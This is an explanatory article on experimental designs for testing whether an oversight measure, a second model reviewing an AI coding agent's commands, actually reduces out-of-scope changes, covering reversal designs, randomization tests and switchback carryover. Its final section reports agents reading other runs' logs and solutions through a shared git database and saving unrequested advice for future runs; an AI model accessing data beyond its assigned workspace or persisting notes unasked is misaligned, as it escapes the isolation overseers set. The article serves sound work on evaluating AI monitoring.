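Suppose unrelated events have a 10% chance each week of moving the example agent's failure rate by three points or more, with rises and drops equally likely. The chance of a misleading drop in the week the review starts is then 5%. The chance that unrelated events shift the rate in the direction expected from the review at all three changes is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. This calculation holds only if the events are independent of the switching. If every switch goes out in a release that also rewrites the agent's instructions, repeating the switch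 doesn't separate the review's effect from that of the new instructions.

### Switching the measure off again

Researchers in psychology and education call an off-on-off-on sequence a reversal design. The most detailed rules for it are in the What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022), which the US Department of Education uses to judge studies of teaching methods. A study must give the effect a chance to appear at three or more different times. An off-on-off-on sequence qualifies because it has three changes. Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010) explicitly rule out off-on and off-on-off in *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation*, a pilot version of the standards. They acknowledge that the minimum of three is a convention with no formal basis.

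Repeating the comparison addresses several problems that weaken a single one. Regression to the mean can explain a drop in failures after a bad week, but it doesn't readily explain why failures rise when the review stops and fall when it resumes. A steady trend can't produce a fall, a rise and another fall.

The handbook's top rating requires six readings in the first phase and five in each later one, for a total of 21. The example team could collect 21 daily readings in three weeks, but each would cover only 50 tasks and have a sampling error of 3.8 points. Even without autocorrelation, the difference between 11 off-days and 10 on-days would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the test could easily miss a real three-point effect. Weekly readings would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points, again ignoring autocorrelation, but the test would take 21 weeks.

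Withdrawing a measure also allows failures it would have prevented. If the review prevents 10.5 out-of-scope changes a week, switching it off for five weeks allows about 53 more. The failure rate also may not return to its old level when the review is switched off. Suppose the rate falls from 8% to 5% with the review on, then rises only to 6.5% with it off because the agent's memory still contains notes about blocked commands. When the review resumes, the rate falls to 5% again. The off-phases average 7.25%, so the estimated effect is −2.25 percentage points instead of −3. The What Works Clearinghouse gives studies with this problem a lower rating but still accepts them as evidence.

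When a measure acts quickly and its effects fade quickly, the team can alternate the conditions every day or every few days. The handbook's top rating requires at least five readings per condition, and a lower rating requires four. Under its rules, no more than two consecutive readings can be under the same condition, unless the researchers randomize the order without restrictions. A regular alternation can coincide with a cycle in the work. If the engineers plan in two-week cycles and send most of their refactoring in the second week, a team that always runs the review in the first week will find an effect even if the review is useless.

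### Measures that can't be withdrawn

Some measures are too important to switch off, and others have effects that persist after they are switched off. The alternative is to introduce the measure to different tools or task types at different times, which education researchers call a multiple baseline design.

Suppose the example agent works on application code, a database and deployment settings. The team starts reviewing commands for one system in week 7, another in week 12 and the last in week 17, and measures failures in all three until week 21. If a vendor update or a change in users' requests caused the improvement, failures would probably fall in all three systems at once. If each system improves only when its own review begins, the review is a much better explanation.

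The What Works Clearinghouse requires at least three such series, with the intervention starting at three different times. Researchers must collect all the series over the same period and keep measuring the systems still waiting after another has started. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the waiting systems had improved too.

The design can miss a real effect when an agent carries lessons from one system to the others. If a blocked database command leads the agent to write a note that makes it more careful everywhere, failures will drop in all three systems in week 7, and the team could mistake the effect for a vendor update. The design works best when the tools touch separate systems and the agent keeps separate notes for each.

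Splitting the data also makes each series noisier, because the 28 out-of-scope changes a week become about nine per system. Over five weeks, the review would cut the count for one system from about 47 to 29, and that drop is only twice the standard error expected from chance alone.

Teams will want to start with the system that has just had the worst week, which brings back regression to the mean. Choosing the order at random prevents this. But three systems have only six possible orders, so a significance test based on the order alone can't give a p-value below 1/6. With four systems there are 24 orders, and the minimum is 1/24, or about 0.042.

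### A randomly chosen start date

If the team can make only one change, it can still choose the date at random. Michiels and Onghena (2018), in *Randomized single-case AB phase designs*, work through an example with 26 readings and at least three on each side of the change, which leaves 21 possible start dates. The researcher draws one of these dates, runs the experiment, and calculates the difference between the average readings before and after the change, then recalculates the difference as if the treatment had started on each of the other 20 dates. The real date gives the largest of the 21 differences, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

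The calculation resembles a check with placebo dates, but here the p-value has a firm basis because every date had the same chance of selection. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that such tests are exact in small samples and valid even with a single treated unit. Random selection also keeps the date from depending on whether the previous week was bad.

The method has a useful property when the readings follow a straight-line trend. Suppose the treatment does nothing and the reading at time $t$ is $b_0 + b_1 t$. If the first $m$ of $n$ readings come before the change, the average time is $(1+m)/2$ before it and $(m+1+n)/2$ after it. The difference between the average readings is therefore

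$$b_1\left(\frac{m+1+n}{2} - \frac{1+m}{2}\right) = \frac{b_1 n}{2}$$

This doesn't depend on $m$, so the trend produces the same difference at every possible start date and can't make the difference at the real one look unusual. Michiels and Onghena illustrate this with ten readings that rise from 1 to 10. An ordinary t-test comparing the first five with the last five gives p = 0.001, while the randomization test gives p = 1.

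The main problem is that the test seldom detects an effect. Michiels and Onghena simulated 3,750 combinations of effect size, trend, autocorrelation, series length and test statistic. With 30 readings, no combination gave an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Some longer series did, but only when the effect was four standard deviations of the noise. The other effect size they tried was one standard deviation, and the review's three points are about 1.2 standard deviations of the example agent's weekly readings. A test with a single randomized change would probably miss an effect of that size even with a year of data.

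Trends make this worse when they move in the opposite direction from the effect. In one set of simulations with 60 readings, the series rose steadily while the treatment lowered it by four standard deviations. Comparing averages detected the effect 0% of the time, because the treatment partly canceled the difference that the trend produced. Comparing only the three readings on either side of the change detected it 80% of the time. That comparison would suit a review that blocks commands from its first day, but it can't detect an effect that builds up slowly.

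Michiels and Onghena recommend more phase changes wherever possible. A team can divide 26 readings into four phases of at least three readings each in 680 ways, compared with 21 ways for two phases. If the team draws all three switching dates at random, the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.048 to 0.0015.

### Paired blocks in random order

The n-of-1 trial repeats the comparison many times and randomizes each repetition. These trials date back to at least 1950, when Quin and colleagues gave arthritis patients a randomly chosen treatment at each of several visits, as Liang and Recht recount in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*. In *Determining optimal therapy* (1986), Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues argued for using n-of-1 trials in ordinary medical practice.

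In the design they promoted, a patient goes through several pairs of treatment periods. Each pair has one period on the drug and one on a placebo or an alternative drug, in random order. Neither the patient nor the doctor knows the order. If a drug's effects linger, the doctor can leave a gap between periods (a washout) or ignore the first readings after each switch (a burn-in).

For the example agent, each period becomes a block, a stretch of time during which the review stays on or stays off. Suppose the blocks last a week and the team runs six pairs. Software draws the order for each pair before the trial begins and does the switching itself, so nobody can postpone an off-week because the work looks risky. The weekly failure rates, rounded to whole percentages, might be:

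| Pair | Order | Off (%) | On (%) | Off minus on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on, off | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | off, on | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | off, on | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | on, off | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | off, on | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | on, off | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The average difference is 19/6, or about 3.2 points in favor of the review.

Pairing limits the effect of slow drift. If the agent's failure rate would rise by 0.2 points a week anyway, drift makes the two weeks in a pair differ by only 0.2 points, and the random order determines which condition it favors. Comparing six weeks off with the next six weeks on would include 1.2 points of drift. The team could instead pick any six of the 12 weeks at random as on-weeks, which allows 924 schedules rather than 64, but some of them put nearly all the on-weeks at the end.

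An urgent incident may force the team to switch the review on during an off-week. The analysis should still count that week as off, because only the original schedule was random. This makes the estimated effect smaller, but it avoids removing the worst weeks from the off-week group.

### The randomization test

The test starts from the assumption that the review has no effect in any week, so each week's reading would have been the same with the review on or off. In pair 1, the team would have recorded 5% in the first week and 10% in the second whichever order was drawn. With the opposite order, the off-minus-on difference would have been −5 percentage points instead of 5.

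Six pairs allow $2^6 = 64$ equally likely patterns of signs. For each pattern, add up the six differences with the signs it gives them:

$$\pm 5 \pm 3 \pm 6 \pm 1 \pm 4 \pm 2$$

The observed total is 19. The largest possible total is 21, when every difference is positive, and the next largest is 19, when only the 1 is negative. Two of the 64 patterns therefore give a total of at least 19, so the one-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Two more patterns give −19 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625.

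Three pairs allow only eight patterns, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/8, or 0.125, however large the differences are. A team that sees 20-point drops in all three pairs would have good reason to believe the review works, but its confidence would come from knowing how much the rate normally varies, which this test doesn't use.

A paired t-test on the six differences gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. This is lower than the randomization test's p-value because the t-test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, and six differences are too few to confirm that. The randomization test relies only on the random draw the team made. If the team had alternated on a fixed schedule, it could still flip the signs of the differences, but it would have to assume that without an effect each difference was as likely to be positive as negative. *Randomization Inference* (2024)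 describes this version of the test, which replaces the random draw with an assumption of symmetry.

Piccininni and colleagues argue that randomization isn't necessary for estimating the effect on one particular subject, provided that conditions stay stable in the sense their model requires. They are right about that model, but a team with a deployed agent can't count on stable conditions. Randomizing takes very little effort and protects against cycles that nobody has noticed.

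The hypothesis of no effect in any week is also strict. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, 2021) reports that critics have considered it uninteresting since the statistician Jerzy Neyman called it "academic" in 1935. Most teams want to know how much the review helps on average, and rejecting this hypothesis doesn't tell them that.

If the team assumes that the review lowers the rate by the same amount $d$ every week, the same test can give a range for the size of the effect. The team subtracts $d$ from each of the six differences and repeats the test. Flipping the signs of some of the differences leaves the total at least as large as before only if those differences averaged $d$ or less before the subtraction. Across all possible selections from the six differences, the two lowest averages are −1 (the fourth pair alone) and 0.5 (the fourth and sixth pairs), and the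 two highest are 6 and 5.5. The second lowest and second highest averages give a 94% interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points. The lowest and highest give an interval of −1 to 6 at 97%, the next confidence level possible with six pairs.

Caughey notes that this kind of exact interval has traditionally depended on some version of the constant-effect assumption. A review that prevents eight failures in a refactoring week and none in a quiet week violates that assumption. Bojinov and Shephard's test of the average effect allows the effect to vary, but it relies on a large-sample approximation, for which 12 weekly readings are probably too few.

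### When one block affects the next

Carryover doesn't invalidate the test of no effect. Bojinov and Shephard's null hypothesis is that no sequence of past or present settings affects any reading. If that is true, there is nothing to carry over, so carryover can't produce a false positive. A small p-value is evidence that the review changed something at some point.

Suppose that having the review on lowers the failure rate by 2 points that week and by 1 more point the following week. Keeping it on all the time would then lower the rate by 3 points, so the effect is $\tau = -3$.

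In a trial with random order within pairs, an off-week follows an on-week whenever the on-week comes first in the pair, which happens half the time. Otherwise it follows the last week of the previous pair, which is itself an on-week half the time. Apart from the very start of the trial, an off-week therefore follows an on-week with probability 3/4, and an on-week follows another on-week with probability 1/4. The expected difference is

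$$-2 - 1\times\tfrac14 + 1\times\tfrac34 = -1.5$$

The trial would find half the true effect of leaving the review on. A separate coin toss for each week would do better, because on-weeks and off-weeks would follow an on-week equally often and the carryover would cancel out. The expected difference would then be −2, which still leaves out the third point of the true effect.

Liang and Recht show how to recover the missing part. They model the reading in week $t$ as

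$$y_t = g_0 x_t + g_1 x_{t-1} + g_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + e_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the review is on in week $t$ and 0 if it is off. The coefficient $g_0$ is the immediate effect, $g_1$ is the effect one week later, and so on. If a separate coin toss decides each week, the team can estimate $g_1$ by comparing readings that follow an on-week with readings that follow an off-week, whatever the current setting. In the example, $g_0 = -2$ and $g_1 = -1$, and adding them gives −3.

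The remaining term, $e_t$, can drift, jump or follow a cycle, as long as it doesn't respond to the schedule. The assumptions about the effect are much stronger. It must fade after review stops, work the same way throughout the trial, and add up from week to week, so that two weeks of review leave twice the carryover of one. An agent could easily violate these assumptions. Its first note about blocked commands may change its behavior more than its tenth, and a vendor update halfway through the trial could change how it responds to the reviewer.

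The method also needs a lot of data. Liang and Recht simulated a 35-day comparison of two drugs whose effects halve each day. With random switching every day, the average estimate of the immediate effect was about 1.03 times its standard deviation, compared with 0.83 for a design that waited five days for the drug to clear. Daily switching was a little better, but neither design would have reliably shown which drug was stronger. Liang and Recht find it "mildly discouraging" that even a simple model of carryover leads to complicated analysis.

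### Human and algorithmic traders in one firm

Bojinov and Shephard applied their methods to an experiment at the hedge fund AHL Partners. In 2016, the fund randomly assigned each order of a certain size in ten stock-index futures markets to either a human trader or an algorithm. The outcome was slippage, or how much worse the order's price was than the market price. The data covered 2,271 orders.

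The method labeled B had 1.11 basis points (hundredths of a percent) more slippage than the other across the ten markets (p = 0.010), or about \$2,200 on a \$20 million order. When Bojinov and Shephard tested the markets separately, the difference was statistically significant in only two, so pooling the results was important. The study provides good evidence that one method was cheaper, but the fund didn't reveal whether that method was the human.

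In three markets, the fund cut the chance of assigning an order to method B from 50% to 25% in July. In a simple comparison of averages, method A's average would then draw more heavily than B's on orders from the second half of the year. If slippage rose under both methods that autumn, A would look worse relative to B than it was. Bojinov and Shephard correct for this by dividing each order's result by the probability of the assignment it received. A team needs the same correction if, partway through a trial, it changes how often its review is on.

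Bojinov and Shephard also looked for carryover from one order to the next two. Of 20 tests in individual markets, two gave p-values below 0.05, both in the same market, and chance alone would produce about one. The pooled randomization tests found no significant carryover, but a large-sample test of the average effect gave p = 0.041 for carryover two orders later. They conclude that there was almost no carryover, which would help explain why the fund could randomize individual orders instead of blocks of time. The example agent's tasks share a codebase and a memory, so the team can't assume that carryover between them is negligible.

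There seems to be no published study in which a team randomly switched an oversight measure on and off for a live AI agent. The trading experiment shows that a company can randomize real work for a year without stopping its business, but the experiment compared two ways of doing a job, not the same job with and without oversight.

### Blinding

Randomization makes the on-weeks and off-weeks comparable before anyone reacts to them, but people may still behave or grade differently once they know which is which. The SAMSON trial of statins (Wood, Howard et al., 2020) shows how much that knowledge can matter.

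SAMSON enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects that appeared within two weeks. Each received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four bottles contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores averaged 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months.

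The participants were right that they felt worse when they took the tablets. In a before-and-after comparison, or even a randomized comparison of statin months with no-tablet months, the drug would have appeared to cause about 8 points of extra symptoms. But about 90% of that increase also appeared with the placebo. After seeing their own results, half of the participants went back to taking statins. The drug explained very little of the group's average increase in symptoms, although the averages don't rule out a real reaction in a few individuals.

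Graders are the easiest people to blind. The team can remove the reviewer's messages from the record and have graders judge only the request and the final state of the files. Suppose a fifth of the agent's out-of-scope changes are borderline, and graders let these pass when they know the review was on. A useless review would then appear to cut the failure rate from 8% to 6.4%. Adding more pairs wouldn't correct this, because the bias would favor the review in every pair and the false effect would only look more certain.

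The What Works Clearinghouse also requires a second person to score at least 20% of the readings, including some in every phase. The two scorers must agree at least 80% of the time or reach at least 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For an agent with rare failures, the 80% rule is too easy to satisfy. Two graders who each flag a random 8% of tasks will agree on 85% of them ($0.92^2 + 0.08^2$), although their kappa is zero. To reach a kappa of 0.6 at that failure rate, they would have to agree on 94%. The example team should therefore use kappa, and check it separately for on-weeks and off-weeks.

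Engineers and other users are harder to blind. They may notice that the agent is slower when a second model reviews each command, and they will notice if the agent reports a blocked command. Engineers who know when the review is on might save risky jobs for those weeks or write narrower requests in off-weeks. Either change would make the review look less useful than it is. The team can keep the schedule secret and add a matching delay in off-weeks. It can also ask users at the end of each week to guess whether the review was on. If they are usually right, the team should check whether the mix of requests differed between on-weeks and off-weeks.

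The agent may also be able to tell whether the reviewer is active. Its instructions might mention a reviewer, and each blocked command reveals that one is present. The closest equivalent to a placebo is a sham review, in which the second model reads every command but its verdict has no effect. The instructions and delays can then be identical in both conditions, although blocked commands will still reveal the real review.

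Comparing the real review with a sham estimates the effect of enforcing the verdicts. If the agent is more careful because its instructions mention a reviewer, that benefit appears in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure it. It is still a benefit of the review, so a team deciding whether to run the review at all should compare it with no review. With enough weeks, the team could follow SAMSON and randomize all three conditions to estimate how much of the improvement comes from enforcing the verdicts and how much from the agent's response to being reviewed.

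## Switchback experiments and carryover

A switchback experiment turns a treatment on and off for a whole system in randomly assigned blocks of time. It resembles an n-of-1 trial, with a system such as a city's taxi fleet in place of a patient. The design dates to the 1930s, when researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows (Hu and Wager, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, 2026). Technology companies now use it to test prices and dispatching rules. Most of the recent theory is about carryover, the effect of the treatment in one block on results in later blocks. For example, a driver sent across town under one dispatching rule is still there when the next rule starts.

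### Randomizing tasks, sessions or time

The example team could toss a coin for each task, for each session (a stretch of work within one conversation) or for each block of time. Randomizing tasks gives the most precise estimate, because a hard day then affects reviewed and unreviewed tasks equally. Over 12 weeks the agent does 4,200 tasks. If half of them get the second-model review and the failure rate stays near 8%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of

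$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92}{2100}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

With six weeks on and six weeks off, the standard error is $2.47\sqrt{2/6}$, or about 1.4 points. A team that randomizes weeks therefore needs about three times as long to reach the same precision.

The extra precision doesn't help if the tasks affect each other. Suppose constant review would cut the failure rate from 8% to 4%. Two of the four points come from blocking commands in the current task, and two come from a cleaner codebase and better notes in the agent's memory, which all tasks share. If the team reviews half the tasks, every task gets about half of the shared benefit, so reviewed tasks fail 5% of the time and unreviewed tasks 7%. The estimated effect is then 2 points instead of 4, and collecting more data narrows the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. Shared reviewers can bias the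 result in the other direction. If a person has to resolve each blocked command, they have less time to check the unreviewed tasks, which then look worse than they would have without the experiment.

Randomizing sessions is a compromise. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes live tests, each lasting two to three weeks, that compared versions of a software agent. Each new conversation got a randomly chosen version and kept it if the user came back, but the same user could get different versions in different conversations. This is fine for comparing two models but riskier for testing a measure that leads people to write narrower requests, because they may carry that habit into conversations without the measure.

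Some agents also carry more from one session to the next than others. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists five that keep no memory between tasks, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Five command-line agents do keep memory between tasks, and in Cline the model itself writes instructions for later sessions. Even an agent with no memory reads files that its earlier tasks changed.

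The example agent has one codebase, one memory and one group of engineers, so the team should randomize time periods, which gives it far fewer random assignments than tasks. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that receives 20,000 requests and randomly draws one fare for each block of 1,000, so it has only 20 independent assignments. Likewise, twelve weekly blocks give the example team 12 assignments, however many tasks each week contains.

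### How carryover shrinks the estimate

Suppose again that the review removes 4 points in the long run, but that its effect builds up and fades gradually. Each day, the reduction moves half the remaining distance toward 4 points when the review is on, or toward 0 when it is off.

Now let the team alternate two days on and two days off. Let $x$ be the reduction on the last day of an off-block. On the two on-days that follow, the reduction is

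$$\frac{x+4}{2} \quad\text{and then}\quad y = \frac{x}{4} + 3$$

On the next two off-days it falls to $y/2$ and then $y/4$. Once the pattern repeats, $y/4$ must equal $x$, so $y = y/16 + 3$. That gives $y = 3.2$ and $x = 0.8$. The reductions are 2.4 and 3.2 points on the on-days, an average of 2.8, and 1.6 and 0.8 points on the off-days, an average of 1.2. The estimated effect is therefore 1.6 points, less than half of the real one. Dropping the first day of each block raises the estimate to $3.2 - 0.8 = 2.4$ points.

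The same steps give the difference between day $j$ of an on-block and day $j$ of an off-block when blocks last $L$ days:

$$4\left(1 - \frac{2^{1-j}}{1+2^{-L}}\right)$$

Strict alternation is the worst case here because every block follows one with the opposite setting. If the team instead chooses each block's setting by coin toss, the reduction just before a block averages 2 points regardless of which setting comes next, and the difference on day $j$ is $4(1 - 2^{-j})$.

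| Block length | Days used | Estimate with strict alternation | Average estimate with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Both | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 days | Second only | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | All | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 7 days | Last four | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Over 12 weeks, seven-day blocks with three days dropped from each leave 48 days of readings, and two-day blocks with one day dropped from each leave 42. The longer blocks also give an estimate closer to 4 points, but they provide only 12 random assignments instead of 42.

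Carryover can also exaggerate an effect. If engineers resubmit blocked jobs as soon as the review is off, failures that would have happened on days with review happen on days without it.

A fixed order can bias a comparison even without carryover. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports a comparison of agents with and without stored memory in which the version with memory ran first in all eight pairs, while the system serving the model slowed by a factor of about 3.5 over several days. The agents gave up 20 times without memory and once with it, but it is impossible to tell from the records whether memory or the order was responsible. In the same project's earlier comparisons, no agent had used memory, because nothing read the stored notes. To catch a similar failure, the example team should check its logs to see that the second model judges every relevant command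 in on-blocks and none in off-blocks.

### Carryover that ends after a known time

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that a setting can affect outcomes for at most $m$ more periods. The reading on day $t$ then depends only on the settings on that day and the $m$ days before it. The effect to estimate, $\tau_m$, is $\tau$ without the first $m$ days of the experiment, because the readings on those days depend on settings from before it began.

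Their estimator uses a day's reading only if the measure was on, or off, for that day and all of the $m$ days before it. It divides each usable reading by the probability that the schedule would make it usable in that way, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Take four days with $m = 1$ and a coin toss every day, and suppose the tosses give on, on, off, off. Day 2 follows an on-day with another on-day, and day 4 follows an off-day with another off-day. Each of those events had a probability of 1/4, so each reading gets a weight of 4:

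$$\hat\tau_1 = \frac{4Y_2 - 4Y_4}{3}$$

If the failure rate is 4% after two on-days and 8% after two off-days, this schedule gives an estimate of −5.3 percentage points instead of −4. Other schedules give different wrong estimates, but the average over all 16 possible schedules is exactly −4.

The team also has to decide how often to toss the coin. With frequent tosses, few days have the same setting for long enough to be usable. With rare tosses, there are few independent assignments. Bojinov and colleagues prove that the coin should be fair and, when $T$ is a multiple of $m$ and at least four times as large, that the tosses should come at the start of periods

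$$1,\quad 2m+1,\quad 3m+1,\quad \dots,\quad T-2m+1$$

In an 84-day experiment with a three-day carryover, the team tosses a coin to choose the setting on day 1, day 7 and every third day after that until day 79, for a total of 26 tosses. The first and last blocks are six days long and the others are three. Each three-day block is usable if it has the same setting as the block before it, which happens about half the time.

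Bojinov and colleagues offer two ways to test the result. One is a randomization test that redraws the whole schedule. The other uses a normal approximation for the average effect, with a variance estimate that tends to be too high because no day can be observed both with and without the measure.

The randomization test can give a small p-value because of an effect the team doesn't care about. Suppose the agent works equally well with the review always on or always off, but every switch disrupts it for a day. The settings affect the readings, so the hypothesis of no effect whatsoever is false, even though keeping the review on has no benefit. Liu and Zhong test the narrower hypothesis that always-on and always-off give the same outcome in every period. They divide the experiment into sections beforehand, keep those that turn out to have one setting throughout, drop the first $m$ periods of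 each, and redraw the setting of each section as a whole. This again leaves less data, since a section made of two blocks has only a 50% chance of being usable.

All of this depends on $m$, the assumed number of carryover periods, and overestimating it is much safer than underestimating it. In a simulation where carryover lasted two periods and the true effect was 3, assuming three periods left the estimate unbiased but raised its variance from 8.0 to 11.9. Assuming one period gave an average estimate of 2.

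A team can try to test its choice of $m$ but will rarely have enough data. Bojinov and colleagues propose running the experiment under two candidate values and checking whether the estimates differ. To distinguish the two, they advise using more than 100 times $m$ periods, which is more than 300 days for a three-day carryover. In their simulation, the test failed to reject a value of $m$ that was too small when the experiment had 1,020 periods (p = 0.163), but rejected it with 2,010 (p = 0.037).

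Liu and Zhong need only one experiment to test $m$. They check whether an earlier block's setting still predicts outcomes more than $m$ periods later. If it does, $m$ is too small, but a negative result doesn't show that $m$ is large enough, because the test may have missed the carryover. They also warn against using the same readings to choose $m$ and to test the effect. In practice, the example team has to choose $m$ beforehand from what it knows about the agent, such as how long a note stays in memory.

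The method also assumes that future settings don't affect current outcomes, which is another reason to keep the schedule secret from the engineers.

### What worst-case optimality promises

The switching times above are minimax-optimal, which means they give the least noisy estimate of any schedule of fair or biased coin tosses when each schedule is judged by the outcomes that make its estimate noisiest. Bojinov and colleagues derived them assuming only that outcomes stay within a fixed limit. This guarantee is useful to a team that doesn't trust any model of its agent.

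However, the worst case is an odd one in which every reading sits at the limit whatever the setting. For the example agent, that would mean an out-of-scope change in every task. A different schedule may well be better for an agent that fails 8% of the time. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, and note that forcing equal numbers of treated and untreated units often gives less variable estimates in small experiments.

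A team that picks blocks of about the right length gets most of the benefit of optimizing the exact switching times. In simulations with a two-period carryover, Bojinov and colleagues compared their schedule with ones that tossed a coin at fixed intervals. Tossing every three periods gave a variance only 1% to 2% higher than their schedule, while tossing every period gave one 28% to 32% higher.

An optimal schedule can still give an imprecise estimate. Suppose the example agent's failure rate is exactly 8% every day, with or without the review, so the true effect is zero. By chance, the 84-day schedule will usually produce more usable on-days than off-days, or the reverse, and the weighted readings won't cancel. The variance formula in Bojinov and colleagues' paper gives a standard deviation of 6 points, which is larger than the 4-point effect in the earlier examples. The team can fix this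 by subtracting the average failure rate from before the trial from every reading, or by dividing by the total of the weights it actually used instead of the expected total. Either change makes the estimate zero in this example.

### Carryover that fades without ending

In the halving example, carryover shrinks every day but never reaches zero, so no value of $m$ is strictly correct. Hu and Wager study this case. They assume the system has a hidden state, such as the drivers' locations, and that the influence of past settings on it decays as $e^{-k/t_{\text{mix}}}$ after $k$ periods, a property called geometric mixing. An effect that halves daily has $t_{\text{mix}} = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 days. They let the environment change in any other way, including through vendor updates and holidays.

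They first consider a simple difference between on-periods and off-periods, with no data dropped. Only the start of each block is badly contaminated, so the bias is roughly proportional to $1/L$ for blocks of length $L$. The number of blocks is $T/L$, so the standard error is proportional to $\sqrt{L/T}$. Longer blocks reduce the bias and increase the noise. The two shrink together when

$$\frac{1}{L} \approx \sqrt{\frac{L}{T}}, \quad\text{so}\quad L \approx T^{1/3}$$

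and the error is then proportional to $T^{-1/3}$. Hu and Wager prove that no choice of block length guarantees a faster rate. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times in an experiment without carryover.

Dropping the first $b$ periods of each block, called a burn-in, largely fixes this. The bias falls exponentially in $b$, so $b$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $T$, and the error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The paper's formula, $b = \tfrac{1}{2}t_{\text{mix}}\ln T$, gives a burn-in of about three days for a 12-week trial of the example agent and four for a year-long one.

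The faster rate applies to the effect on the days that remain, which may differ from the effect on all days. Suppose the review halves the example agent's failure rate, which is 9% on weekdays and 5.5% at weekends without review. The review then lowers the rate by 4.5 points on weekdays, 2.75 at weekends and 4 on average. If every block starts on a Monday and the team drops the first three days, the estimate covers only Thursday to Sunday, where the average effect is 3.6 points. Eight-day blocks would avoid this because the dropped days would shift by one day of the week with each block.

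Hu and Wager propose a correction that works with any block length. When the coin toss gives two consecutive blocks the same setting, the start of the second block has no carryover from a switch. They keep those early readings and count them about twice, to stand in for the early readings they still drop after a switch. The resulting estimate converges to the average effect over all days at nearly the same fast rate.

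They tested these methods on a simulated ride-sharing service, using 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds. Dropping the first 800 seconds of each block cut the bias from 2.64 to 0.56 and raised the standard error only from 2.60 to 2.69. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect rose from 78% to 92%. In another simulation with slower carryover, the intervals never contained the true effect unless the start of each block was dropped.

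A burn-in matters less in a short trial. Suppose the example agent's true rate varies between blocks with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the team assigns each seven-day block by coin toss. Over 12 weeks, using all seven days gives a bias of 0.6 points and a standard error of 1.4, for a typical error of 1.5. Dropping the first three days of each block reduces the bias to 0.1 but raises the standard error to 1.6, so the typical error is about the same. Over a year, the burn-in reduces the typical error from 0.9 to 0.8. Even a small improvement is worth having, because a confidence interval doesn't account for bias.

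Hu and Wager suggest choosing a burn-in by plotting the estimate against burn-in length and picking the length at which the estimate levels off. The team should do this on an earlier experiment, since tuning the burn-in on the readings it will analyze can invalidate the intervals. Block lengths can also vary. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the distribution of block lengths the design choice and lets the chance of switching depend on how long the current setting has lasted.

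### Several units at once

A team whose agent works in separate places can switch the oversight measure on and off at different times in each place. Missault and colleagues developed such a design for an online shop, using items for sale as the units. Each item is treated for the same number of days, and the same share of items is treated every day, so an event that affects all items on one day can't favor either condition.

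In simulations with 10,000 items, 14 days and a one-day carryover as large as the immediate effect, the balanced design missed the effect 7% of the time. The miss rate was 29% when each item was randomized independently each day, and 67% when each item stayed in one condition for all 14 days. Most of the gain over fixed assignment comes from comparing each item with itself, because a few items account for a large share of sales.

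A live test of new item titles gave a similar result. The balanced design used 17,000 groups of related items for two weeks and found a 2.6% fall in purchases per visit, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 4.1%. A conventional experiment with nearly five times as many groups, run for twice as long, gave a consistent but less precise estimate: a fall of 4.1%, with an interval from 0.5% to 7.6%.

*Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds a way to handle carryover from the previous period. It compares units that stayed on with units that stayed off, and adjusts the random assignment each period to keep those groups similar.

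These designs assume that one unit's setting doesn't affect another's outcome. Missault and colleagues grouped different sizes and colors of the same product for this reason. The example agent would meet this assumption if it served four product teams, each with its own repository, agent memory and engineers. The review could then run for two teams each week, and a vendor update would affect teams with and without the review at the same time. If the teams shared a codebase, they would count as one unit.

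### Where carryover persists in an agent

Carryover through an agent's memory and files has no natural time limit, whereas carryover in a taxi experiment is limited because drivers finish their trips within an hour or so.

| Where carryover persists | Example | What a reset can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A note about a blocked command | Restore a saved copy |
| Rule files | An instruction that an engineer added after a failure | Restore a saved copy |
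| Code repository | Damage from an unreviewed week | Hide old work from the agent, but not undo changes the team needs |
| Caches | A search index built from damaged files | Delete and rebuild them |
| Outside systems | A sent email or a changed customer record | Usually nothing |
| People | Engineers who have learned to write narrower requests | Nothing |

Agents can also find unplanned channels between runs. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), several coding agents worked separately on the same problem, identifying Quran verses in speech transcripts. One run of OpenAI's Codex had its own working folder, but the folder shared a database with the main repository in git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Codex used that database to read logs from earlier runs and the unfinished solution of a Claude run on another branch. Claude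 twice saved unrequested advice for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The only reason no later run loaded the advice was that each run used a new folder name.

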